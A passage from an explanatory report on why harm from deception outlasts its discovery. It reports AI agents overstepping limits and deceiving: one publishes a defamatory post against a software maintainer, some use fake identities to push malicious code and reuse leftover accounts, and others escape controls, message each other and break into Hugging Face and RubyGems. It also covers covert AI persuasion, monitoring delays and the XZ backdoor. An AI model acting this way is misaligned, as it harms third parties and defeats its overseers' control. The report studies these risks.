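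The South Coast board had no such criteria, so each member could weigh health, cost, legal risk and public opinion as they saw fit. A member might have counted the emails, ignored them, or used them to justify a decision already made. Members may not know how much the emails affected them, and those who voted no have a reason to deny that forged messages swayed them. US courts are also reluctant to question officials about their reasoning. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said a trial judge should not have let lawyers question a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision.

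In elections, the secret ballot also makes it hard to tell how many votes a deception changed. In the annulled first round in Romania, only 2,740 votes separated the second and third candidates. If investigators had found 3,000 forged ballots for the candidate in second place, they could have subtracted them and shown that she didn't belong in the runoff. They can't do the same with TikTok videos, because some viewers already supported Georgescu, others ignored the videos, and those who were persuaded can't be matched to their ballots.

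Courts can avoid the problem by requiring less than proof of a changed result. In *Rozier*, the court considered whether the process had been fair, and in *Hazel-Atlas*, the court held the deceiver to its own judgment that the lie was worth telling. Under the reasoning in *Hazel-Atlas*, Klink would find it hard to deny that the emails mattered to the South Coast vote after claiming that they had decided it. But Hartford's role in writing the article was beyond dispute, whereas someone would first have to establish how many of the South Coast emails were sent without consent, and who knew.

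## Published falsehoods and changed opinions after correction

A court can annul a vote, as Romania's did, but it can't undo the opinions a campaign leaves behind. Correcting a public deception means dealing with the copies of the false statement, the beliefs people formed from it, and what they did because of those beliefs, since fixing one doesn't fix the others.

Suppose a trade newsletter repeats the purchasing company's announcement about its saving. A reader concludes that the company's AI agent is a skilled negotiator, and her firm pays $30,000 to use the same agent for a year. On day 40 the company deletes the announcement and admits that the agent lied, but the newsletter's copy is still online. The reader may never see the admission, or she may see it and still think the agent is good at bargaining. Her firm has already paid, even if she changes her mind completely.

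The evidence on corrections comes mostly from experiments in which researchers made a false video or told an AI model to persuade people. None involved an AI system that deceived the public on its own initiative. In the closest real case, an AI agent published an attack on a software developer in February 2026.

### Copies that outlive the original

Science has an unusually formal system for correcting published falsehoods. A journal that *retracts* a paper announces that readers should no longer rely on it, and usually marks the version on its own website. But it can't mark copies people have already downloaded, or later papers that repeat the claim to readers who never open the original.

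Schneider, Ye and colleagues (2020) tracked citations of one retracted paper over 11 years. The paper, a 2005 clinical trial, had reported that omega-3 supplements reduced inflammation in patients with a lung disease. The journal *Chest* retracted it in 2008 because of falsified data, but other researchers kept citing it. Of the 112 later citations whose wording Schneider's team could check, 107 didn't mention the retraction, even though it was public and permanent. The fraud was committed by a person rather than an AI, and one conspicuous case can't show how often this happens with retracted papers in general.

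### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a charting library downloaded about 130 million times a month, and helps decide which changes to accept. In February 2026, an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change meant to make the library slightly faster. Shambaugh rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to take part in each contribution. The agent then published a blog post attacking him, according to his own account, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

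In its attack, the agent claimed that Shambaugh had turned the code down because he felt threatened by AI and wanted to protect his "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says it also presented invented details as fact. The programmer Willison (2026) gives a matching account of the rejected change and the agent's reply, which linked to its post.

It's less clear whether this was deception. The agent had something to gain, since public pressure might have got its code accepted, and anyone who believed the post would have had a false idea of why Shambaugh refused it. But a model that had misread the refusal could have written the same text, and a guess about someone's motives is closer to an opinion than to a statement of fact. The post also failed to get the code accepted, and the maintainers later decided that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth adding. The case is therefore evidence of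 how long a published falsehood can last, but not of a gain that an AI system kept.

The attack is dated 11 February, and Shambaugh had discovered it and published a reply by the next day. In a follow-up post, he estimated that about a quarter of the comments he had seen sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to the agent's post. This was his impression rather than a count, and some commenters may have sided with the agent without being misled, because they think projects should accept code from AI. The pattern is still plausible, because readers who followed a link to the attack had no reason to see his correction, which was on a different website.

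The technology news site Ars Technica then falsely attributed quotations to Shambaugh in its coverage. Its editor-in-chief later apologised and admitted that an AI tool had fabricated them, according to Slashdot's *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes*. Ars Technica took the article down, but an archived copy survived, and Shambaugh linked to it to document the mistake.

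The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, he said he hadn't ordered the attack or read it before publication. He says that when the agent told him about negative feedback, he replied only that it should act more professionally. He left it running for six days after the attack appeared and hasn't made clear why. His anonymous account is hard to check, but if it's accurate, the person best placed to correct the falsehood wasn't reading what his agent published.

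The agent posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. The attack was still online when Financial Express' *It got rejected. Then it wrote a hit piece* covered the case. Shambaugh worries that a future employer's software could find the attack and report that he is prejudiced. A human employer might look further and find his reply, but software that summarises search results for hundreds of applicants might not.

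### Why a corrected belief keeps its influence

Even someone who sees and accepts a correction may keep using the false claim in their reasoning, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. One common explanation is that the claim explained something and the correction offers no replacement. If the newsletter's reader had attributed the purchasing company's good results to its agent's bargaining, the admission leaves those results unexplained, and she may go back to crediting the bargaining. Another explanation is that people remember a vivid claim better than its correction.

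The effect appears even when people learn that something is fake before they see it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, ran three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. They *preregistered* all three, recording their hypotheses and methods before collecting data. In the first two, participants watched a *deepfake*, a realistic fake video made with AI, in which a fictional local official seemed to admit taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat.

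Some participants first read a warning that this particular video was a deepfake. After watching it, everyone rated the person's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty) and explained their answer. The midpoint was "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer when the only evidence is a fake confession. In the first two experiments, a control group watched a version in which background noise covered the confession.

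The table shows how many participants judged the person guilty and gave the video's content as a reason.

| | Fake video, no warning | Fake video, specific warning | Confession inaudible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (bribe) | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| Experiment 2 (bribe) | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| Experiment 3 (eating meat) | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

In the second experiment, the warning cut the share by almost half, but the share was still more than four times as high as in the control group.

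Some of these viewers may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at people who had seen a warning and said the video was fake. About half of these 129 people still relied on the video to conclude that the person was guilty (28 of 52 in the first experiment, 21 of 47 in the second and 15 of 30 in the third). The groups are small, and the second includes people who had read only a general warning that deepfakes exist.

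Because the setting was fictional, participants might have judged the official guilty as a film audience judges a character, without thinking the events were real. Clark and Lewandowsky can't rule this out, although no participant's written explanation suggested it. Participants also knew about the fake from the start, whereas a correction on day 40 reaches people who have believed a falsehood for weeks and perhaps repeated it to others. The experiments don't show whether such a correction would work better or worse.

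False warnings can also do damage. Clark and Lewandowsky told some participants that a genuine video was a deepfake. In the second experiment, 89.7% of participants who received no warning found the official guilty because of the real video, compared with 65.8% of those who received the false warning. In the third, the difference was much smaller (83.3% against 78.9%), and the difference in average guilt ratings wasn't statistically significant. Researchers use the term *liar's dividend* for the advantage a guilty person can gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. An operator confronted with a genuine recording of its agent's lie could try the same defence.

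### Fact-checks and politicians' reputations

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment by Michael Hameleers and three colleagues that is closer to an ordinary correction, because the fact-check came after the video. The researchers showed real or altered political videos to more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. In the American deepfake, the Democratic politician Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with those who had stormed the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Some participants then read a point-by-point refutation. The researchers contacted everyone again two days later, and again three days after that.

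Participants found the fake videos much less believable than the genuine ones, but their opinions of both politicians still fell. Opinions fell most among people who had supported the politician beforehand. Fact-checks made the videos even less believable but didn't repair either politician's reputation, so a fact-checker who measured only belief in the videos would have counted the fact-checks as a success.

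By the end of the week, however, most of the damage that the fact-check couldn't undo had faded. This is reassuring for a politician whose next election is a year away, but not for one who faces voters the next morning, because their votes will count even if their opinion of her recovers by the weekend.

A real campaign might also do more lasting damage than a single experiment. Seeing the video twice increased the harm among Americans, and a campaign could show it every day. But real voters would see other news about the politician, which might help her recover sooner. The researchers collected their data in 2021, using voice actors and videos with minor visual faults. They chose statements so out of character that viewers had good reason to be suspicious. A more plausible fake might persuade more people, and this experiment can't show how quickly its effects would fade.

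### Choices that people keep after learning the truth

Opinions matter partly because people act on them, and an action can remain in place after the opinion has changed. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured both opinions and actions in an online bookshop. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue in which a random fifth of the books were labelled as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

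One group used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top. Participants in the other groups each talked to one of five leading AI models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some of these groups, the model only displayed the sponsored books first, while in others it was also instructed to persuade participants to choose them. At the end, the researchers told everyone about the promotion and identified the sponsored books.

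| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Fall in share keeping their book after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | 1.2 points (not statistically significant) |
| AI model, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| AI model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | About 5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | 5.0 points |
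| AI model told to persuade and hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | About 5 points |

Detection accuracy is the share of books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no promotion scored zero, and they account for most of the low scores. When the model was hiding its intent, only 14.6% of participants reported any bias.

The model was less persuasive when it hid its intent, but its persuasion was also harder to notice. Compared with the search page, open persuasion raised the choice of sponsored books by 38.8 percentage points, and hidden persuasion raised it by 18.3, about half as much. If 1,000 shoppers used each system, hidden persuasion would lead to about 183 more sponsored choices than the search page, and about 850 of the 1,000 shoppers exposed to it would report no bias.

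These models were following the researchers' instructions, and the experiment doesn't depend on them having said anything false. It fits the broad definition of deception that includes strategic omission, because participants mistook a promotion for neutral advice. The sponsor would benefit.

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take $1 instead. They decided once before the researchers revealed the promotion and again afterwards. The 5-point fall in the share keeping their book is only limited evidence that people stood by their choices, because just 30% to 39% of participants, depending on the group, had kept their book before the disclosure. The rest had already taken the dollar, so the disclosure couldn't make them reject the book. Among the people who still had a book to give up, a fall of 5 points is about one in seven.

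The offer also couldn't show whether people wished they had chosen a different book, because the only alternative was a dollar. If someone learned that the model had steered her but the promoted book was worth $3 to her, she would keep it, even if she would have enjoyed another one more. And the 5-point figure covers everyone in the group, including people who had picked an unsponsored book and had less reason to reconsider.

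Participants hadn't spent their own money. A customer who had paid $15 might be angrier about the steering, but she would also have to ask for a refund. Participants only had to tick a box in a survey to reverse their choice, and most who had kept the book still didn't.

### Changed opinions and money already given

AI models can also change political opinions in a single conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), AI models and people tried to persuade members of the British public. Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a neutral subject.

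Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, raised support by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat did. AI models raised it by about 12.9 points more than the neutral chat, 4.6 points above the debaters. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

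The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, so the persuasion wasn't designed as deception. The models wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI. The 12.9 points therefore indicate how far a short conversation can move opinions, not how much someone could gain by lying, and people persuaded by accurate facts have nothing to correct.

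In the final experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations for Save the Children. A charity keeps a donation even if the donor's opinion later changes. In an invented example, an AI fundraiser for a different charity falsely tells a man that the charity's clinic will close on Friday unless he helps, and he gives £20. A month later he barely remembers the appeal, so there may be little false belief left to correct, but the charity still has his £20. He can recover it only through a refund or a payment dispute, and he has no reason to seek either unless someone tells him about the lie.

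Fading opinions therefore limit the deceiver's future gains more than its past ones. The man may not give again, but forgetting the appeal doesn't undo his first donation. Nor does forgetting undo a signature on a petition or a purchase of shares made because of a false report.

### Disclosure before the conversation

People can resist persuasion better if they know about it in advance. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults. Each participant talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. The chatbot had instructions to use facts and evidence and to conceal its goal. It behaved identically for everyone, but participants received different information beforehand:

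- **No disclosure:** support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale.
- **An "AI-generated" label:** support rose by 13.1 points.
- **The same label plus the chatbot's instructions,** including its goal, its method and the order to conceal that goal: support rose by 6.3 points.

The label alone made no meaningful difference, probably because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5% of those who saw no label wrongly remembered seeing one. Learning the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect on participants. Those who knew the purpose mentally argued back more and were more aware that someone had tried to persuade them.

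This seems to conflict with the bookshop experiment, where a warning and "Sponsored" labels lowered the choice of sponsored books only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But the bookshop's disclosure was less informative. It told readers that the chatbot would promote some products, while Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants read their chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to hide its goal. Readers also may not mind that someone promoted a novel if it sounds enjoyable, but may be more protective of their political opinions.

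Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose issues on which AI had already proved persuasive and tested a single model, so the effect may differ for other issues and models. It may also weaken as people get used to such notices. Even with full disclosure, half of the shift remained.

The experiment doesn't show what would have happened if participants had learned the chatbot's instructions only after the conversation. By then they would have weighed its arguments without the suspicion that the disclosure produced. Advance notice also requires someone who knows the purpose and is willing to state it. Openness hurt the campaign in this experiment, since informed participants found its methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The purchasing company couldn't have warned the supplier about a lie that it didn't know its agent would tell.

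### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich covertly used AI accounts to try to persuade users of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments over about four months, sometimes posing as an invented person, such as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The researchers told the moderators only after they had finished collecting data, and the moderators told users in April 2025.

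The researchers planned this deception, so it is a case of people using AI to deceive. They stood to gain data and a publication. After users protested and Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish, which removed much of that gain.

The effect on users was harder to reverse. Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and the AI accounts had collected more than 100. The deltas gave the moderators a list of people who had said the comments influenced them, which most victims of a published falsehood don't have. A moderator could have written to each one. But a delta doesn't show whether a user was persuaded by a sound argument or by trust in a survivor's account, and only the second would give her a reason to change her mind back on learning that an AI wrote the comment.

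The list also leaves out everyone who read the comments without replying. Someone who read the invented survivor's story in December and repeated it to a friend might never have seen the moderators' announcement in April, and the friend would have been even less likely to hear about it.

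## Trust and permissions built up before discovery

A changed opinion can also lead to wider access, as when the purchasing company raised its agent's spending limit. Suppose the company also stops reading the agent's messages to suppliers, gives it a login to the stock system, and lets it start other agents to handle small orders. Each step saves staff time, and nothing seems wrong until day 40.

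### How a good record turns into access

People supervise AI agents less as they get used to them. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of its coding agent Claude Code, found that experienced users increasingly let the agent run without approving any of its actions by hand. New users did this in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Growing trust may not explain the whole rise, because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default and some users may have changed a setting they never liked.

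Trust can also spread before agents have much of a track record. The Blaze (2026) suggests that people have begun letting agents manage their money partly because stories of serious failures are rare, though this is a journalist's impression rather than a measurement. The article also quotes the investor David Sacks, who calls read-only access to bank accounts a sensible interim step. Read-only access would stop an agent from making payments, but not from passing on what it had read.

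### What remains after a permission ends

Taking away a permission stops future use but doesn't reverse past use. A lower spending limit, for example, doesn't cancel earlier orders. Other permissions leave different things behind:

| Permission | What taking it away stops | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading confidential files | Further reading | Copies, and the knowledge of anyone who received them |
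| Changing the company's software | New changes | Code the agent has already added, and programs that depend on it |
| Opening accounts with outside services | New accounts | Existing accounts, with passwords the agent chose |
| Delegating work to other agents | New delegations | Access that those agents already have |

Delegated access can be the hardest to revoke. If the purchasing agent started three other agents and gave each its own login, those three logins still work after the company cancels the first agent's. The company has to find them, and its only list may be one that the purchasing agent wrote.

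### What a clean record proves

The company might defend its trust with a simple calculation. Suppose the agent has completed n acts without a fault, and each act had the same unknown probability p of being faulty, independently of the others. The chance of a completely clean record is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a record only 5% likely:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

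Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 acts without a fault, the upper bound on an agent's fault rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing all 300 without a fault.

The calculation counts only the faults that someone notices. If reviewers catch one lie in five, 300 apparently clean acts put an upper bound of about 5% on the rate of all lies, not 1%. The purchasing agent's record looked clean until day 40, although it already contained a lie.

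A more serious problem is the assumption that every act carries the same risk. This is reasonable for many errors, since an agent can misread an email about a small order as easily as one about a large order. It fails if the agent deceives only when the stakes are high. Suppose 294 of the 300 orders were worth $1,000 each and six were worth $100,000 each. An agent that lies only about large orders would handle all the small ones honestly, so only the six large orders provide evidence about how it treats large ones. Solving the equation with n = 6 gives an upper bound of 39% for these orders, which make up two thirds of the money.

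A record with no large orders puts no bound on the risk of allowing them. Companies often face this problem when they raise an agent's spending limit. An agent that could never spend more than $10,000 has no history of handling $100,000, so its record doesn't cover the orders that the new limit allows. Small orders then work like a test that the agent can recognise. Raising the limit in small steps and checking the first few orders at each level would provide better evidence, but an agent could still wait for a larger opportunity.

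### The XZ Utils backdoor

People have exploited a clean record in this way. XZ Utils is free software for compressing files, and many versions of the Linux operating system include it. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces how someone using the name Jia Tan gradually took over much of his role:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 October 2021 | Tan sends a first, harmless change |
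| April to June 2022 | Other accounts, probably fake, complain about slow progress and press Collin to share control |
| 30 December 2022 | Tan adds code directly, the first clear sign of having permission to do so |
| 18 March 2023 | Tan publishes a release for the first time |
| 19 January 2024 | Tan moves the project's website to a service that Tan controls |
| 23–24 February 2024 | Tan adds a *backdoor*, a hidden way into computers that run the software, and releases it |
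| 28 March 2024 | The developer Andres Freund reports the backdoor privately, and Debian, a version of Linux, withdraws the release |
| 29 March 2024 | Freund warns the public |

As co-maintainer, Tan could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). Tan had contributed for almost 28 months before adding the backdoor, and Freund reported it 34 days later. *Tar Trap Caught*, a MetaFilter forum discussion, gives an unofficial count of more than 700 earlier changes by Tan, most of them legitimate. If 700 changes were all clean, the upper bound on the rate of bad changes would be about 0.43%, or one in 230. Even a rate that low would have been little reassurance, because a single backdoored release could have exposed a very large number of computers.

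Discovery prevented most of that harm. According to TechTarget, Freund said that few versions of Linux had adopted the affected releases, and most of those were pre-release versions. Debian went back to version 5.4.5 on the day of his private report. But the last release Collin had built himself was 5.4.1, so even the replacement dated from the period when Tan was publishing releases.

The rest of the clean-up took longer. Tukaani's *xz backdoor* (2024), on the project's own website, records that GitHub, which hosted the code, suspended both maintainers. Collin, who had done nothing wrong, got his account back on 2 April. He stopped the project's shared email address from forwarding to Tan and removed the web address that pointed to pages under Tan's control. He published clean releases on 29 May, two months after the public warning. The project left the malicious files in its version history,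 where they are harmless because the history never contained the trigger they need.

Copies of the backdoor elsewhere lasted much longer. In August 2025, 16 months after Tan's permissions ended, the security firm Binarly reported in *Persistent Risk* that the backdoor was still present in public Docker images, ready-made bundles of software that developers download and build on. TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images* says the firm found 35 such images when it looked only at those based on Debian, and that developers had built further images on some of them. Debian declined to remove its old images because they were outdated.

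### An AI agent and a maintainer who refused

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to add malicious code to a real public software project without first earning any trust. While working on a cybersecurity exercise, the agent used fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026).

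AISI had run the exercise 122 times with seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The test conditions were permissive. AISI gave the agents open internet access, turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, and didn't tell them to avoid manipulating people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task by permitted means, but agents also misbehaved in runs without this mistake. The technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The results show that an agent can attempt this kind of deception without being told to, but not how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

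The maintainer could still refuse, whereas Collin had given Tan permission to add code without asking. AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. A maintainer who had already merged hundreds of good changes from the same agent might have looked less closely.

The incident also shows why stopping an agent may not end the access it has created. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. By then, later agents had found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind on GitHub. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained.

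### Checking the earlier work again

Discovery also casts doubt on the deceiver's earlier work. On the day Freund published his warning, developers asked for extra scrutiny of recent changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because Tan had helped with them. Vegard (2024) thought the changes were safe but agreed they needed another look. Two days later, Velvindron (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that Tan had also disabled a separate security feature.

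Collin reviewed the changes made between December 2022 and March 2024. The most common verdict in his notes on Tukaani is "OK". He found ordinary mistakes, some useful improvements and code that he had asked Tan to write. The first change he identifies as preparation for the backdoor dates from January 2024. He had to reread the previous year's work to establish that it was largely legitimate.

A larger review took place in 2021, after researchers at the University of Minnesota sent faulty changes to the Linux kernel to see whether its developers would notice. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board had to re-examine 435 contributions linked to the university, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*. Sharma reports in *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* that the work took more than 80 developers. Sharma gives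 a lower total of just over 150 contributions and says that a senior developer reversed 37 of them.

The review found that none of the deliberately faulty code had reached the main version of the kernel, according to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*. But it had missed an account that a visiting student had used to send four more changes. The university named the address in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

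Reviewing an AI agent's work could take far more time. If checking one of the purchasing agent's orders takes 20 minutes, checking 300 takes 100 hours. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent, each with 300 orders, the total is 5,000 hours. A lie by one copy is a reason to suspect the others because they run the same model, whereas a lie by one employee doesn't usually cast doubt on colleagues. The company could check the largest orders first, where the agent had the most to gain, and accept some uncertainty about the rest. AISI has a similar problem and is auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody noticed at the time.

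None of this effort benefits the deceiver, so it isn't part of the deceptive gain. It is still a burden that begins when the deception is discovered, and it grows with the amount of work the agent did beforehand.

### Whether trust returns

Discovery can reduce the deceiver's gain by making people less willing to trust the deceiver again. Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow (2006), in *Promises and lies*, tested this with 262 participants, mostly aged 19 to 22. In each round, a participant received $6 and could keep it or pass it to a partner. Passing tripled the money to $18, and the partner then decided how much to return.

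The partner didn't exist, and the researchers had fixed its choices in advance. Every participant saw it return nothing in the first two rounds and $9 in each of the next five. For half of the participants, the partner also promised before each of the first two rounds to return $12. Among participants who received no later message, those who received the false promises were 35 percentage points more likely to pass the money in round two, even though they had just seen the partner break its first promise.

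Selfish choices accompanied by lies did more lasting damage to trust than selfish choices alone. When the partner had been selfish but hadn't lied, trust largely recovered once it began returning money. In the researchers' statistical model, the long-run chance of passing money was 37 percentage points lower after the lies. A new promise to behave well raised passing in round three by 58 points if the partner hadn't lied, but by only about 7 points if it had. An apology made no significant difference in either case, perhaps because it didn't mention the lies or offer any money back.

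The researchers also calculated what the partner would have earned per round. These are averages across participants who received different messages before round three:

| | Partner lied | Partner didn't lie |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds 1–2 | $12.10 | $8.53 |
| Rounds 3–6 | $3.95 | $6.48 |
| Long run (estimate) | $5.49 | $8.01 |

Lying gained the partner about $7.14 over the first two rounds and then cost it $2.53 a round, so three more rounds would have erased the gain. Here detection does remove the gain, without a court or a refund, because the deceiver still needs the person it deceived.

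Trust may recover less well in real relationships than in Schweitzer and colleagues' experiment. Participants saw what their partner would have returned even when they kept their money, but someone who stops dealing with a deceiver may never see it behave honestly. The experiment also used strangers in a short game, and people may forgive a software agent more or less readily than a person. After the Minnesota affair, the university apologised, but according to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the Linux board also wanted it to have its changes checked internally before submitting them, which makes renewed trust depend on checks rather than on an apology.

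Losing trust affects only later dealings, so if the game had ended after round two, the partner would have kept its $7.14. The loss also affects only the identity that people recognise. The supplier can refuse to deal with the purchasing company again, or demand to see any rival offer, but whoever used the name Jia Tan could start again under another. The agent in AISI's test considered doing the same when someone challenged its code.

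## How long it takes to discover deception by AI agents

People can cancel a contract, recall a payment or withdraw a permission because of a lie only after someone discovers the lie. In the AI agent incidents with the best-documented dates, agents broke into computer systems rather than deceiving people for gain, but these incidents still show how long an agent's misconduct can go unnoticed. A lie in an ordinary email may take longer to discover because it sets off no security alarm.

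### Half an hour when the company sees everything

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. The company reviews each session within 30 minutes after it ends. This is close to the best case, because OpenAI runs the agents and keeps the logs, so it can see everything they do.

The 30-minute figure measures how soon a review happens, not how often it catches deception. The 30 minutes also start only when the session ends, so if an agent deceives someone in the first minute of a six-hour session, the review may come almost six and a half hours later. Even then, the purchasing agent's lie would look like an honest message in the review.

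### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped the company's controls and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. This was an intrusion, not deception, so it is evidence only about delay. The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives these dates:

- **About 26 May:** an internal team notices agents reaching the internet without permission and leaving messages for one another.
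- **27 June:** a monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test but advise that the test doesn't need to stop.
- **5 July:** a second alert follows after the agents' activity knocks out an internal server. Staff take the server offline and rebuild it, and the tests resume on 7 July.
- **11–13 July:** agents break into Hugging Face.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing whose agents did it.
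- **17 July:** OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's own data.
- **19 July:** an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI starts a new investigation.
- **20 July:** OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began, and about 55 days after its staff first saw signs of trouble. It already had much of the evidence but hadn't connected it. The leaders handling the July alert didn't know about the agents' message board, although another team had seen it in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

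Staff responded faster to the last alert, and began stopping the tests on 19 July, about five and a half hours after it arrived. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that much of the agents' work against Hugging Face took only 13 hours. An equally quick response to an alert on 11 July might have interrupted the break-in.

OpenAI later ran an automatic reviewer from its commercial products on some of the sessions involved, and the reviewer flagged many of the agents' dangerous actions. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew that those sessions contained misconduct, so the result doesn't show how often the reviewer would catch an unknown case or how many false alarms it would raise.

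Reuters had reported the delay in July, citing unnamed sources. Its story, carried by The Straits Times as *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, said Hugging Face had contained the threat and called the FBI before OpenAI noticed. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the story contained "several inaccuracies" but didn't respond when Reuters asked what they were, so it isn't clear which parts the company disputes. OpenAI's report agrees with Reuters on the dates of the break-in, the attribution and the public announcement, but Reuters dated the agents' escape attempt to around 9 July, whereas OpenAI found that they had reached the internet on 8 July.

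### When outsiders find the source first

RubyGems, a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language, discovered an attack quickly but learned who was behind it only four months later. Agents began uploading malicious packages on 5 May 2026 and added more than 2,000 on 11 and 12 May, according to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*. A member of the RubyGems security team reported the attack publicly on 12 May. RubyGems closed new sign-ups for four days.

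On 11 September, an AI safety group called the Nightingale Collective published a report attributing the attack to OpenAI's agents. The group understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them its agents were involved. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after the group's report came out, and said the agents had been using the platform for harmless tasks.

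Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests that OpenAI stayed silent either because it still couldn't find the attack in its own logs or because it knew and chose not to tell the victim. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* supports the first explanation. It reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that OpenAI's employees realised its AI was responsible only after the Nightingale Collective had found the attack.

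The same article describes another late discovery. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found signs that OpenAI's agents had used two hijacked accounts to probe Hugging Face on 13 May. Researchers who reviewed his evidence found no sign that the probing led to a breach. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, and its August report describes an agent using someone else's Hugging Face credential that day. But the researchers told Reuters that the probing appeared to go further than the report described.

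RubyGems could close sign-ups without knowing whose agents were attacking it, but a deceived supplier can't claim damages until it knows who lied.

### The Medicare portal

Australia's Medicare case, which involved an intrusion rather than deception, shows how much time can pass after discovery. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates in Australian time, drawing on documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

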